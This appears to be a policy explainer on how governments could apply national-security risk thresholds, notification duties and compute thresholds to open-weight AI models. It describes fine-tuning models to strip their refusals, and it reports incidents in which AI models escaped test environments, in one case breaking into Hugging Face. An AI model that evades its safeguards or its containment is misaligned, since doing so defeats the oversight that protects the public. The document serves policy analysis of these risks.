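# Applying national-security risk thresholds to open-weight AI models

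## What open-weight models are and what the government has to decide

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers it learns in training, are public, so anyone can download, run and change it. A national-security risk threshold is a level of danger that a government sets in advance. Once a model reaches it, officials stop treating the model as an ordinary product and may ask to test it, attach conditions to its release or try to prevent the release. Such a threshold is hard to apply to open-weight models mainly because nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

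The models at issue are foundation models, which developers train on broad data and people can adapt to many tasks. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes how they work. A model turns an input, such as a user's question, into an output, and its weights determine the output. Training adjusts the weights over many examples. Anyone who has the weights and the software to run them effectively has the model.

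The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls. Users send text through a website or a programming interface and get text back. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, sometimes with the code and training data. Some arrangements fall in between, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers. Public download is what matters here, because once anyone can download the weights, no one controls who has a copy.

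Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some open-weight models are small enough to fit on a personal device while others need specialised hardware, and that most of the capable ones are now Chinese.

### One model, downloaded and changed

In August 2025 OpenAI put the weights of a model called gpt-oss-20b on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the model has 21 billion parameters (roughly the same thing as weights), comes with a permissive licence, and runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

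As released, gpt-oss reasoned in English when asked in Spanish for the capital of Australia, then answered in Spanish. *Fine-tuning with gpt-oss and Hugging Face Transformers* (Beeching, Gallouédec and Tunstall, 2025) shows how to change the language of the reasoning. The three downloaded the weights and fine-tuned the model, which means they trained it a little further, on 1,000 example conversations with reasoning in several languages. Their method trains a small set of additional weights and then merges them into the originals. The training took about 18 minutes on one data-centre chip. The user could then choose the language of the reasoning, for example German for the question about Australia. This also worked for Chinese and Hindi, which were not in the examples. The tutorial also shows how to upload the changed model so that others can use it.

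The same procedure can also remove some of a model's safeguards, the measures that stop it from giving dangerous help. For the gpt-oss models, OpenAI filtered some material on weapons of mass destruction out of the training data and trained the models to refuse unsafe requests. The refusals depend on the same weights that Beeching and colleagues altered, so someone can train the refusals away using examples in which the model complies. OpenAI did this itself to the larger gpt-oss-120b, making non-refusing versions for biology and cybersecurity to see what an attacker would get. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could do the same after release, and that the company could not then add protections or revoke access.

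People routinely remove the safeguards from open-weight models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports thousands of open-weight text models that users have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. It also says that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim of tamper-resistance is to make removing them difficult. Filters that run alongside the model are even weaker, because a user who has the weights can leave them off.

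### What a developer can do after release

If a closed model turns out to be good at helping criminals break into company networks, the developer can monitor for this use, because requests pass through its servers, and block the accounts responsible. It can also patch the model by retraining it or adding a filter, and every user gets the patched version at once because there is no other. If all that fails, it can withdraw the model. A government can use this last power too. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the US administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

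The developer of an open-weight model has none of these powers over copies that other people run. It can publish a better-behaved version, but nobody has to switch to it. It can take the file down from Hugging Face, but people who already have the weights can pass them on. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users download pieces of a file from one another, so there was no central copy to remove. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, lists much the same powers in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and concludes that they are "lost permanently" on release.

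Users also get around the safeguards of closed models, with cleverly worded prompts or through the fine-tuning services that some developers sell. As NTIA points out, though, the developer of a closed model can respond, for instance by screening the data that customers send in, and such measures do not work reliably once the weights are public.

The loss of control also benefits users, so it is not simply a defect that better engineering might fix. AISI lists among the benefits of open weights that an organisation can run a model privately, with no data going back to the provider, and can build on it knowing that the provider cannot alter or retire it. A hospital with confidential records may want this. A remote off-switch would make the model less useful to the hospital, even if someone could design one that users couldn't remove.

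Officials therefore need to make the decision before release. If they delay a harmless model by mistake, they can release it a month later with some harm to the developer and its users, but they cannot undo the release of a dangerous one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also concludes that the decision belongs before release, because users can copy, modify and rehost the weights out of the developer's sight.

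The evidence tends to come late, because most research on what models can do covers models that have already been released. NTIA warned that proof of a risk serious enough to justify a restriction might appear only after the models that pose it. Closed models usually reach a capability first, which gives officials some advance notice of roughly what to prepare for. In July 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber ability. But someone still has to examine the particular model a developer wants to publish to determine whether it is dangerous.

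### The definition in Executive Order 14110

In the United States, the question dates to October 2023, when President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*. The order introduced the "dual-use foundation model", a category meant to identify models that might threaten national security.

The order's category covered models trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of the data and nobody has to label the examples. A model also had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, be applicable across a wide range of contexts, and perform at a high level, or be easily modified to do so, on tasks that posed a "serious risk" to security, national economic security, or public health or safety. The order gave three examples of such tasks, introduced by "such as", so other tasks could also qualify.

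The first was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This depends on how much further a non-expert gets with the model than without it, so extensive chemistry knowledge alone does not qualify a model. The order named four stages (designing, synthesising, acquiring and using a weapon), and a model could help a lot with the design but hardly at all in the laboratory. NTIA observed that making the physical agent takes expertise and equipment, so information may not be the main obstacle.

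The second example was enabling powerful offensive cyber operations by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws against a wide range of targets. This example doesn't mention non-experts, so a model that made a skilled team of government hackers much faster would fit the wording as well as one that enabled a teenager to break into networks. The order left open what counts as "powerful" or as a wide range.

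The third, and vaguest, was "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" by deception or obfuscation. The model's own behaviour could pose this danger, even without a malicious user.

A model met the definition even if its developer supplied it with safeguards meant to keep users from the dangerous capability. This provision matters more for open weights than any of the examples, because it made the test what the model could do, regardless of how it behaved in ordinary use. That test is debatable for a closed model, since the developer continues to maintain the safeguards. It seems plainly right for an open-weight model, since 18 minutes of fine-tuning can remove them, and the definition's phrase about easy modification supports the same conclusion.

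The size condition has aged less well. NTIA read "tens of billions" as a minimum of ten billion parameters, but admitted that many capable open-weight models were smaller and that newer small models were catching up with older large ones. The performance condition was also weak, because the order did not specify the level at which performance became "high" or a risk "serious".

The gpt-oss models show why that gap mattered. Both are general-purpose and exceed the minimum of ten billion parameters, so whether they met the definition would depend entirely on their performance. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b and reported that it stayed below the company's own "High" level in biology and chemistry, in cyber operations and in AI self-improvement. In the first two areas, it stayed below that level even after OpenAI had fine-tuned it as an attacker would. That is decent evidence that the model fell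 outside the definition, but OpenAI set the "High" level for its own purposes, and the order gave no official threshold to compare it with.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 with Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). This ended the legal basis for requiring developers to report on dual-use models. Six months earlier, NTIA had delivered the study of open weights that the order called for, which found that the evidence did not yet settle whether restrictions were warranted. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, has since brought back government examination before release, on a voluntary basis and with a focus on cyber capabilities. The old definition no longer has legal force, but it still shows what officials were worried about, and any successor has to define the terms it left undefined.

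### Three questions in one

In July 2026 a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, came close to the performance of the leading American models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) recounts how this set off an industry campaign to defend open weights. Dozens of companies, including Google and OpenAI, signed an open letter urging Washington not to restrict such models. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, led the effort, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign. Both sides had money at stake because Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that people run open ones on. Much of the dispute was hard to follow because the participants were answering different questions.

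The government has to decide whether a given model is dangerous. That depends on what the model can do, which tests can establish at least partly. The developer's plans for distributing the model affect only which version to test. MacCarthy (2026) gives an example in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, got into an outside company's systems during a security test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that it would be odd to exempt the successor from testing because of that business decision. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees that open models should be tested. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, he opposes a ban on open weights and asks for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

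Marginal risk is the danger that releasing a model's weights would add, compared with not releasing them. OpenAI assessed this separately from capability for gpt-oss-120b. It first asked how capable the model could become in an attacker's hands, then whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. It found that the release would not, because existing open models scored nearly as well on most of the tests. NTIA cautioned, however, that the existence of equally unsafe open models does not make it wise to publish another, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that small increases in risk can accumulate into a large one.

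Commentators also disagree about whether a restriction would work. MacCarthy quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who argues that a US ban would stop only law-abiding Americans, since published weights are "shared globally in minutes". MacCarthy replies that people generally get weights from platforms like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that American law can reach those firms. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also thinks controls can work if applied at the right chokepoints. Amodei's objection is narrower than Peng's. He doubts that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would hinder attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Amodei and MacCarthy could both be right, because Amodei is discussing restrictions on business use and MacCarthy is discussing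 restrictions on hosting.

Any combination of answers is possible. A model may be dangerous even though its release changes little, because an equally capable one is already in circulation. A release may also add a great deal of danger when the developer is in a country whose government will not stop it. Testing is useful even where no restriction would hold, because people who defend networks or plan for epidemics can use the results to learn what is coming and roughly when. Finding that a model is dangerous is not enough to justify forbidding its release, because the answer to either of the other two questions might change the decision.

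For an official with a particular model to judge, the work runs in this order:

1. Settle who must tell the government about a model, what they must hand over and how long before release.
2. Use the amount of computation that went into training as a cheap first filter, to find the models that deserve a closer look.
3. Turn "serious risk" into a capability threshold, a stated level of performance that tests can detect.
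4. Test whether the model can carry out cyberattacks.
5. Test whether it gives people real help in making biological weapons.
6. Test the model again as an attacker could change it, with the refusals trained away and new skills trained in.
7. Compare the result with what people can already do without the release, which means choosing a baseline and defending the choice.
8. Choose a response, anywhere from leaving the developer alone to opposing publication, and weigh what it would cost.
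9. Find out whether the government could enforce a restriction on developers, hosting companies and users who would rather not comply, including those abroad.

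## Who must notify the government, of what, and when

US federal law does not currently require developers to notify the government before publishing a model's weights. Executive Order 14110 created such a requirement in 2023, but it ended when President Trump revoked the order. The scheme that followed in 2026 is voluntary and, by every account so far, excludes open-weight models. Binding rules cover these models in the European Union and California, and soon will in New York, but only the European rule gives officials warning well before a release.

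### The reporting duty of 2023

Section 4.2 of the 2023 order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, dual-use foundation models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the President collect information from industry for national defence. A company had to describe its training activities, identify who held the weights, explain how it protected both, and report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The order defined these models by their dangerous capabilities, but there was not yet an agreed way to measure those capabilities, so it used a compute threshold instead.

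In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reporting routine. Anyone in the United States who was carrying out a training run above the threshold, or planned one within six months, would notify the Bureau each quarter. The Bureau would then send questions, and the developer would have 30 days to answer.

The proposal made no exception for open weights, though it fitted closed models better, because questions about protecting weights from theft no longer matter once a developer releases them. The rule also set no waiting period before release, so a company could have answered truthfully and published the next day. Officials would mainly have gained advance notice, perhaps half a year, that a large model was coming and from whom, which is long enough to arrange testing and agree on terms of access. Commerce never finalised the rule,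 and the revocation left it with nothing to implement.

### Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to notify the European Commission. The term covers the most capable models, and the Act presumes that a model qualifies based on its training compute. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model qualifying or of learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power long in advance, so they will usually know before training ends. According to the Act's recitals, early notice is particularly important for open releases because compliance is harder to secure once the model is out. A provider may argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk, but it must still notify the Commission.

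The Act's open-source exemption frees developers of openly licensed models with public weights from keeping technical documentation for regulators and for firms that build on the models. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Developers of those models have the same obligations whether the weights are open or closed, including evaluating the models and reporting serious incidents.

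California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

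Neither state exempts open weights, but neither gives officials time to act before a release, because a developer can post its report and its weights at the same time. Incident reporting also works less well for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer that has published the weights may hear of an incident only from the news, if at all.

### Bills in Congress

Two federal bills would go further, but neither has become law. S. 2938, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would set up an evaluation programme in the Energy Department and bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they take part. Officials could demand the system's weights and training data, and a developer that deployed one without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

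The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would sort developers by size. Every developer that trains a model above the bill's compute threshold would have to publish a report before or at deployment. They would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident, such as stolen weights or loss of control of a model, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if the incident threatened imminent death or serious injury.

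A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to register with Commerce, adopt a public safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, and submit a quarterly summary of the risks from models it uses internally. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to let in a licensed outside assessor, who would report to Commerce at least every six months.

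Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to others for use, modification or copying, which plainly covers posting the weights. The bill also lists the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if it calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that sold access to a model and published its weights a year later could therefore owe a second report. That seems right, since publishing the weights removes most of the controls that the first report would have described. But the bill, like the state laws, allows developers to submit the report at the same time as they release the weights.

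| Measure and status | Trigger | Who must notify | Deadline | Content | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and Commerce's proposed rule (order revoked, rule never final) | Training run above 10^26 operations, current or planned within six months | Developers in the US | Each quarter | Training plans, security, who holds the weights, red-team results | Included |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Provider, wherever it is based | Two weeks after meeting the trigger or foreseeing it | Evidence on the trigger; later, serious incidents | Included once there is systemic risk |
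| California's SB 53 (in force) and New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Deployment of a model above 10^26 operations; a safety incident | Frontier developer, with most duties on large ones | At or before deployment; for incidents, 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | Transparency report; incident report | Included |
| S. 2938 (bill) | Deployment of a model above 10^26 operations | Developer | Before deployment | What the Energy Department requests, including weights | Included |
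| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Deployment of a model above the compute threshold; a safety incident | Frontier developer, with more duties on larger ones | At or before deployment; 72 hours for incidents | Risk assessments and their results; incident report | Included; a later release of weights can require a second report |
| Executive Order 14409 (in force, voluntary) | The NSA's classified cyber threshold | Nobody; developers may volunteer | Access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | The model itself | Reportedly excluded |

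### The voluntary framework of 2026

The last row of the table shows the scheme American officials actually have. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as covered frontier models, using a classified test of cyber ability. It also told several agencies to design a framework with developers by 1 August. Under this framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early and use it to strengthen critical infrastructure.

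By its own terms, the order does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models. Developers can legally decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service identified the resulting gaps in July: major developers might decline, officials might draw the criteria too narrowly, and the review might be too short to find the risks.

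The order does not distinguish between open and closed models. But its timetable assumes that trusted partners get a model before the public does, because the 30 days are counted back from the date the partners get access. A developer that releases the weights to everyone at once has no such earlier date, so officials would have to count back from publication.

Commentators dispute how voluntary the scheme is in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that companies now effectively need permission, citing events that began within weeks of the order. On 12 June, Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July it got clearance for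 a broad release. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which usually opposes regulation, also describes a de facto licensing regime.

Those cases are good evidence that the government can pressure developers of closed models, but much weaker evidence that it can pressure developers of open ones. Commerce could get Mythos withdrawn because Anthropic controlled access to it. For an open-weight model, the same pressure works only before release, so officials need to know in advance that a release is coming, and the framework does not ensure that they will.

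### What is known of the unpublished text

The administration finished the framework by its deadline and went through it with selected companies on 4 August, but has not published it. The secrecy is partly a choice because, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out, the order classifies the cyber benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. Companies at the August meeting could not scan or photograph the document, so much of what outsiders know comes from participants' memories.

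Those participants told Axios that the framework covers only closed models that perform at the state of the art and endanger national security (*Scoop*, August 2026). The framework does not clearly define either of the last two conditions. During the 30-day review, the model is kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the company's own employees have limited access. Officials from several agencies share the review. They asked companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, because an early version may differ a good deal from the released one.

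The definition was no clearer a month later. One source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a September report on incident reporting, that it amounts to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The same report revealed that the final text has no process for reporting incidents publicly. That omission matters because in July two unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. A duty that begins at deployment would not have covered them.

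The exclusion of open-weight models is well attested. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cite three people familiar with the policy, and Axios adds that the framework expressly disclaims any restriction on open models after their release. The exclusion may not be permanent, since Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told the industry at the same August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed which models the framework covers as unknown to the public.

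Accounts differ on whether the framework covers foreign models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering open-weight models made by American companies, which could suggest that Chinese ones remain subject to the framework. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) gives a more plausible account, in which the framework relies on companies cooperating because they want to stay on good terms with Washington, and Chinese laboratories have little reason to want that. Chinese open-weight models are therefore outside the framework too, and officials have considered other tools for them, including trade restrictions and conditions on American firms that host them.

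The secrecy is hardest on the companies the framework leaves out. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the text, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the preview. For some companies that work with open weights, the exemption has drawbacks as well as benefits. They do not know whether they may submit a model voluntarily, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that some of them fear customers will drift towards closed models that look "government-approved".

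### Whether open weights should be exempt

MacCarthy credits the exemption in part to a lobbying campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association, which were fighting proposals for export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. Nvidia staff took part in the August meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and Jensen Huang had met the Commerce Secretary and President Trump the week before. Industry lobbying continued in December, when the Business Software Alliance pressed lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that they lower costs across many sectors (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026). The lobbying doesn't make the exemption wrong, but opposing a ban is different from opposing a test, and MacCarthy thinks the campaign won more than it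 needed.

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defends the exemption in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026). He argues that a closed developer submits the same model, safeguards and hosting environment that customers will use, while an open-weight model turns into thousands of variants after release as people fine-tune it, compress it and connect it to tools. A federal test of the original could be out of date within days, and users might still take it as a seal of approval. Months of legal and compliance work would also burden small American developers most, which would benefit China. Oktenli would instead scrutinize systems in use, where a model has passwords, a browser and access to live networks.

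The point about variants is correct, but it is a better argument against relying on safeguards than against testing capability. Someone who fine-tunes a model starts from what it can already do, so officials who test the original learn roughly what every later user begins with. Testing systems in use would help where a hospital or bank runs the model, but it would miss a criminal who runs one on rented hardware without seeking approval. Oktenli also ends by proposing that "capability should trigger scrutiny", which is hard to reconcile with an exemption that depends on how the developer distributes the model.

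MacCarthy accepts that users can strip the safeguards from open weights but thinks developers should still build safeguards, since people can defeat those of closed models too. This argument is weaker than it looks, because only the developer of a closed model can respond to an attack. MacCarthy's argument from evidence of misbehaviour is stronger. Cybersecurity researchers found that Kimi K3 escaped its test environment much as closed models had, although it did not break into anyone else's systems.

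Each side also has a diplomatic argument. Oktenli expects that delaying American releases will help China. MacCarthy would require any model sold in the United States, open or closed, to comply with American safety rules, and thinks the exemption removes a reason for China to cooperate. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that the exemption might help Chinese developers of open models, and doubted that the administration wants this.

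On balance, the case for a blanket exemption is weak. The cost to small developers is a real concern, but a size or capability threshold would address it more directly, and the review applies only to models near the frontier anyway. Some of the review's terms would also burden an open-weight developer less, because the logs and secure rooms exist largely to protect trade secrets in the weights, and this developer plans to publish the weights within the month.

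### When the notice should come

Notice at the start of training is easy to give and hard to dispute, since a company knows how much computing power it has reserved. It also leaves time to plan. But at that point nobody knows what the model will be able to do, so most of these notices will concern models that turn out to be harmless. An official who acted on them alone would be delaying developers based only on how much computing power they had.

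If a worrying test result triggers the duty to notify, the government receives fewer and more useful notices, provided that someone runs the test. But the notice can come late, and a developer that tests in the last week before launch will not welcome government involvement when customers are waiting and the announcement is written.

The third possibility is to require notice a fixed period before release, which matters more for open weights than for closed models. A report on launch day is tolerable for a closed model because the developer can still change or withdraw it, but once weights are published, a report comes too late to affect the release. For open-weight models, the FRONTIER Act would therefore have to specify a number of days instead of "before, or concurrently with", whether or not it keeps that phrase for other models.

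These options work better in combination. A developer could send a short notice when it starts a training run above the compute threshold, so that officials know to expect a review, then deliver the near-final weights and its test results 30 days before publication. The 30-day period comes from Executive Order 14409 and may be too short for a slow laboratory study or too long for a small company short of cash. Officials would know the period was wrong if reviews regularly ended without a conclusion, or if they regularly cleared models in the first week but still held them for the other three. They would know the trigger was wrong if developers had never had to give notice of the models that worried outside testers.

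### Who should give it

Every measure in the table starts with the original developer. It is the natural party to ask because it knows how it trained the model, has the staff to answer questions, and is the only one that can decide to delay the release.

It is harder to decide which modifiers should have to notify the government. Fine-tuning is so quick and cheap that a duty on everyone who does it would overwhelm officials with notices about harmless changes. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model using more than a third of its original training compute becomes a provider with duties of their own. This threshold exempts hobbyists, but it also exempts the more worrying case of a small modification that deliberately trains a dangerous skill into a model.

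The FRONTIER Act is less clear. It counts the computing power of the original training run together with any later fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Commerce would have to write regulations on substantial modifications, but the bill leaves open whether the original run counts when another company carried it out. If it counts, a student who fine-tunes a very large open-weight model for an afternoon might become a frontier developer, and if it does not, almost no modifier is covered. A workable rule would probably ignore most modifiers and apply to those who publish a version they have trained for a listed dangerous skill, however little compute they used.

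A third candidate is the site that hosts the weights. Hugging Face did not train the models on its site and cannot be expected to know what each one can do, but it could check whether a very large new model comes with a notice to the government. The FRONTIER Act puts duties only on developers. A duty on hosts would help most when the developer is abroad, because the host may be the only party that American law can easily reach.

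Whether a foreign developer must notify the government depends on the statute's wording. The 2024 proposal covered people and companies in the United States, which left out Moonshot, the Chinese maker of Kimi K3. EU rules cover any provider that places a model on the EU market. The FRONTIER Act applies to entities "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which looks broad enough to include a Chinese laboratory with American users, though the laboratory might not comply. If a developer gives no notice, officials can still download the model the day it is released and test it immediately. This costs little and needs no one's cooperation, but it does not replace advance warning.

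### The incentive not to test

A law that required notice only from developers who knew that their model posed a serious risk would reward them for not finding out. A start-up about to publish its weights could spend several weeks testing whether the model helps people make a pathogen. If the result were reassuring, the start-up would not have to notify the government, just as before the test. If the result were bad, it would have to give notice and face a delay, and it would have created a document that could later turn up in court. Without the test, it would have no duty to notify and could honestly say so.

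The usual reply is to use a trigger that developers necessarily know about, such as training compute, and to make the tests compulsory. Both are necessary, because an objective trigger determines who must report but does not ensure that they have test results to submit. Section 4.2 of the 2023 order required companies to report the results of relevant red-team tests, so a company that had run few of them would have had little to report.

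The FRONTIER Act closes the gap for only some developers. The report due at deployment must cover each assessment of catastrophic risk that a company has carried out under its safety framework, but only developers above the $50 million and $1 billion thresholds must have a framework. A smaller company could train a model above the compute threshold, assess nothing, and publish a complete and truthful report that it had made no assessments. The bill forbids knowingly inaccurate statements, but that does little about a company that avoids learning of a risk by not assessing it.

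Larger developers would have to assess each model against risk thresholds that they identify themselves, within minimum requirements that Commerce would set. They would need an outside assessor only once their revenue reached $5 billion. These tiers reflect fairly well what a company can afford, but they are a poor guide to the danger of open-weight models, because a developer that gives its weights away may earn very little from a very capable model.

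Under compulsory testing, developers also have a reason to test badly. A model tested with little time, few tools and clumsy instructions will get a low score, which looks the same as a low score from a harmless model. So the law must specify who runs the tests or who checks them. NTIA recommended in 2024 that the government standardise testing and auditing methods and, "if appropriate", compel audits. S. 2938 would bring in federal evaluators. The 2026 framework already has officials examine closed models themselves, which solves the problem for developers who volunteer, but it excludes open-weight models, which cannot be recalled after release.

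It is uncertain how much the incentive to avoid testing matters in practice. OpenAI tested a version of gpt-oss-120b modified as an attacker might modify it, and published the results, when no federal law required it to test. A large company with a reputation to protect may therefore test anyway, but this is weak evidence of what a start-up with six months of money left would do. The objection is probably decisive against a duty based only on what the developer knows. Combining an objective trigger with tests that someone other than the developer runs or checks probably answers most of it.

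Officials could also detect when developers were avoiding the search for dangerous abilities. Those developers' reports would list few assessments, and outside testers would keep finding dangerous abilities in models whose developers had reported none. Outside testing is unusually easy with open weights because any competent laboratory can download the model and repeat the test. The results come too late to prevent that model's release, but they give officials good grounds to insist on testing the developer's next model themselves.

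## Using training compute as a first filter

Most of the laws with a notification duty rely on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. 5,000 of these chips would therefore need more than ten weeks to perform 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros).

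Regulators like training compute as a first filter because a developer knows it, at least roughly, before training starts. The company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model. Measuring it doesn't require a dangerous test, such as asking a model to help design a pathogen.

Compute is also an indirect sign of danger. Researchers have found that models trained with more compute predict their data better, in regular patterns called scaling laws. Models that predict better tend to be more capable, and more capable models may be able to do more harm. Each of these links is loose, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore describes compute as "only a very imperfect proxy for risk".

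American texts mostly use a threshold of 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act uses 10^25. Executive Order 14110 also set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA and proteins, which lapsed with the order. When the order came out, 10^26 was more than any known model had used in training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations.

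### Estimating the compute of an open-weight model

Training compute is usually estimated as C = 6ND, where C is the compute in operations, N is the number of parameters active for each token and D is the number of training tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

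N counts only the active parameters because many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through a small part of the network. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters per token out of 671 billion. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

C = 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. A model with 50 billion active parameters needs about 33 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP and about 333 trillion to reach 10^26.

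The same calculation works for newer models whose developers publish both figures, as DeepSeek did in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and Moonshot in *Kimi K2* (2025).

| Open-weight model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 30% |
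| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is so close to the European threshold that whether it crosses depends on which computation is counted. The formula covers only pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Under a recital of the AI Act, the total also includes later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would leave these out because they are hard to measure and usually small, around 1% of pre-training compute and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of. An additional 3% would put V4-Pro over the threshold. The formula is also approximate, since it omits some of the computation used to relate distant tokens to one another, so an outsider can't use it to determine whether V4-Pro crosses the threshold, though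 DeepSeek could do so from its own records.

Kimi K3, the model behind the July 2026 dispute over open weights, is larger. According to *Kimi K3* (2026), it has 104 billion active parameters, so it would cross the European threshold of 10^25 at about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot had already used nearly that many for Kimi K2, so K3 is likely above that threshold. It is very probably below the American threshold of 10^26, which would have required about 160 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as V4-Pro was trained on.

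### How dangerous models stay below the threshold

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, says a training compute threshold works only if two conditions hold. Training advanced models must require large, monitored clusters of chips, and models trained below the threshold must remain harmless. Developers could undermine the first condition by spreading one training run over many small clusters. The second condition is currently more at risk, for several reasons.

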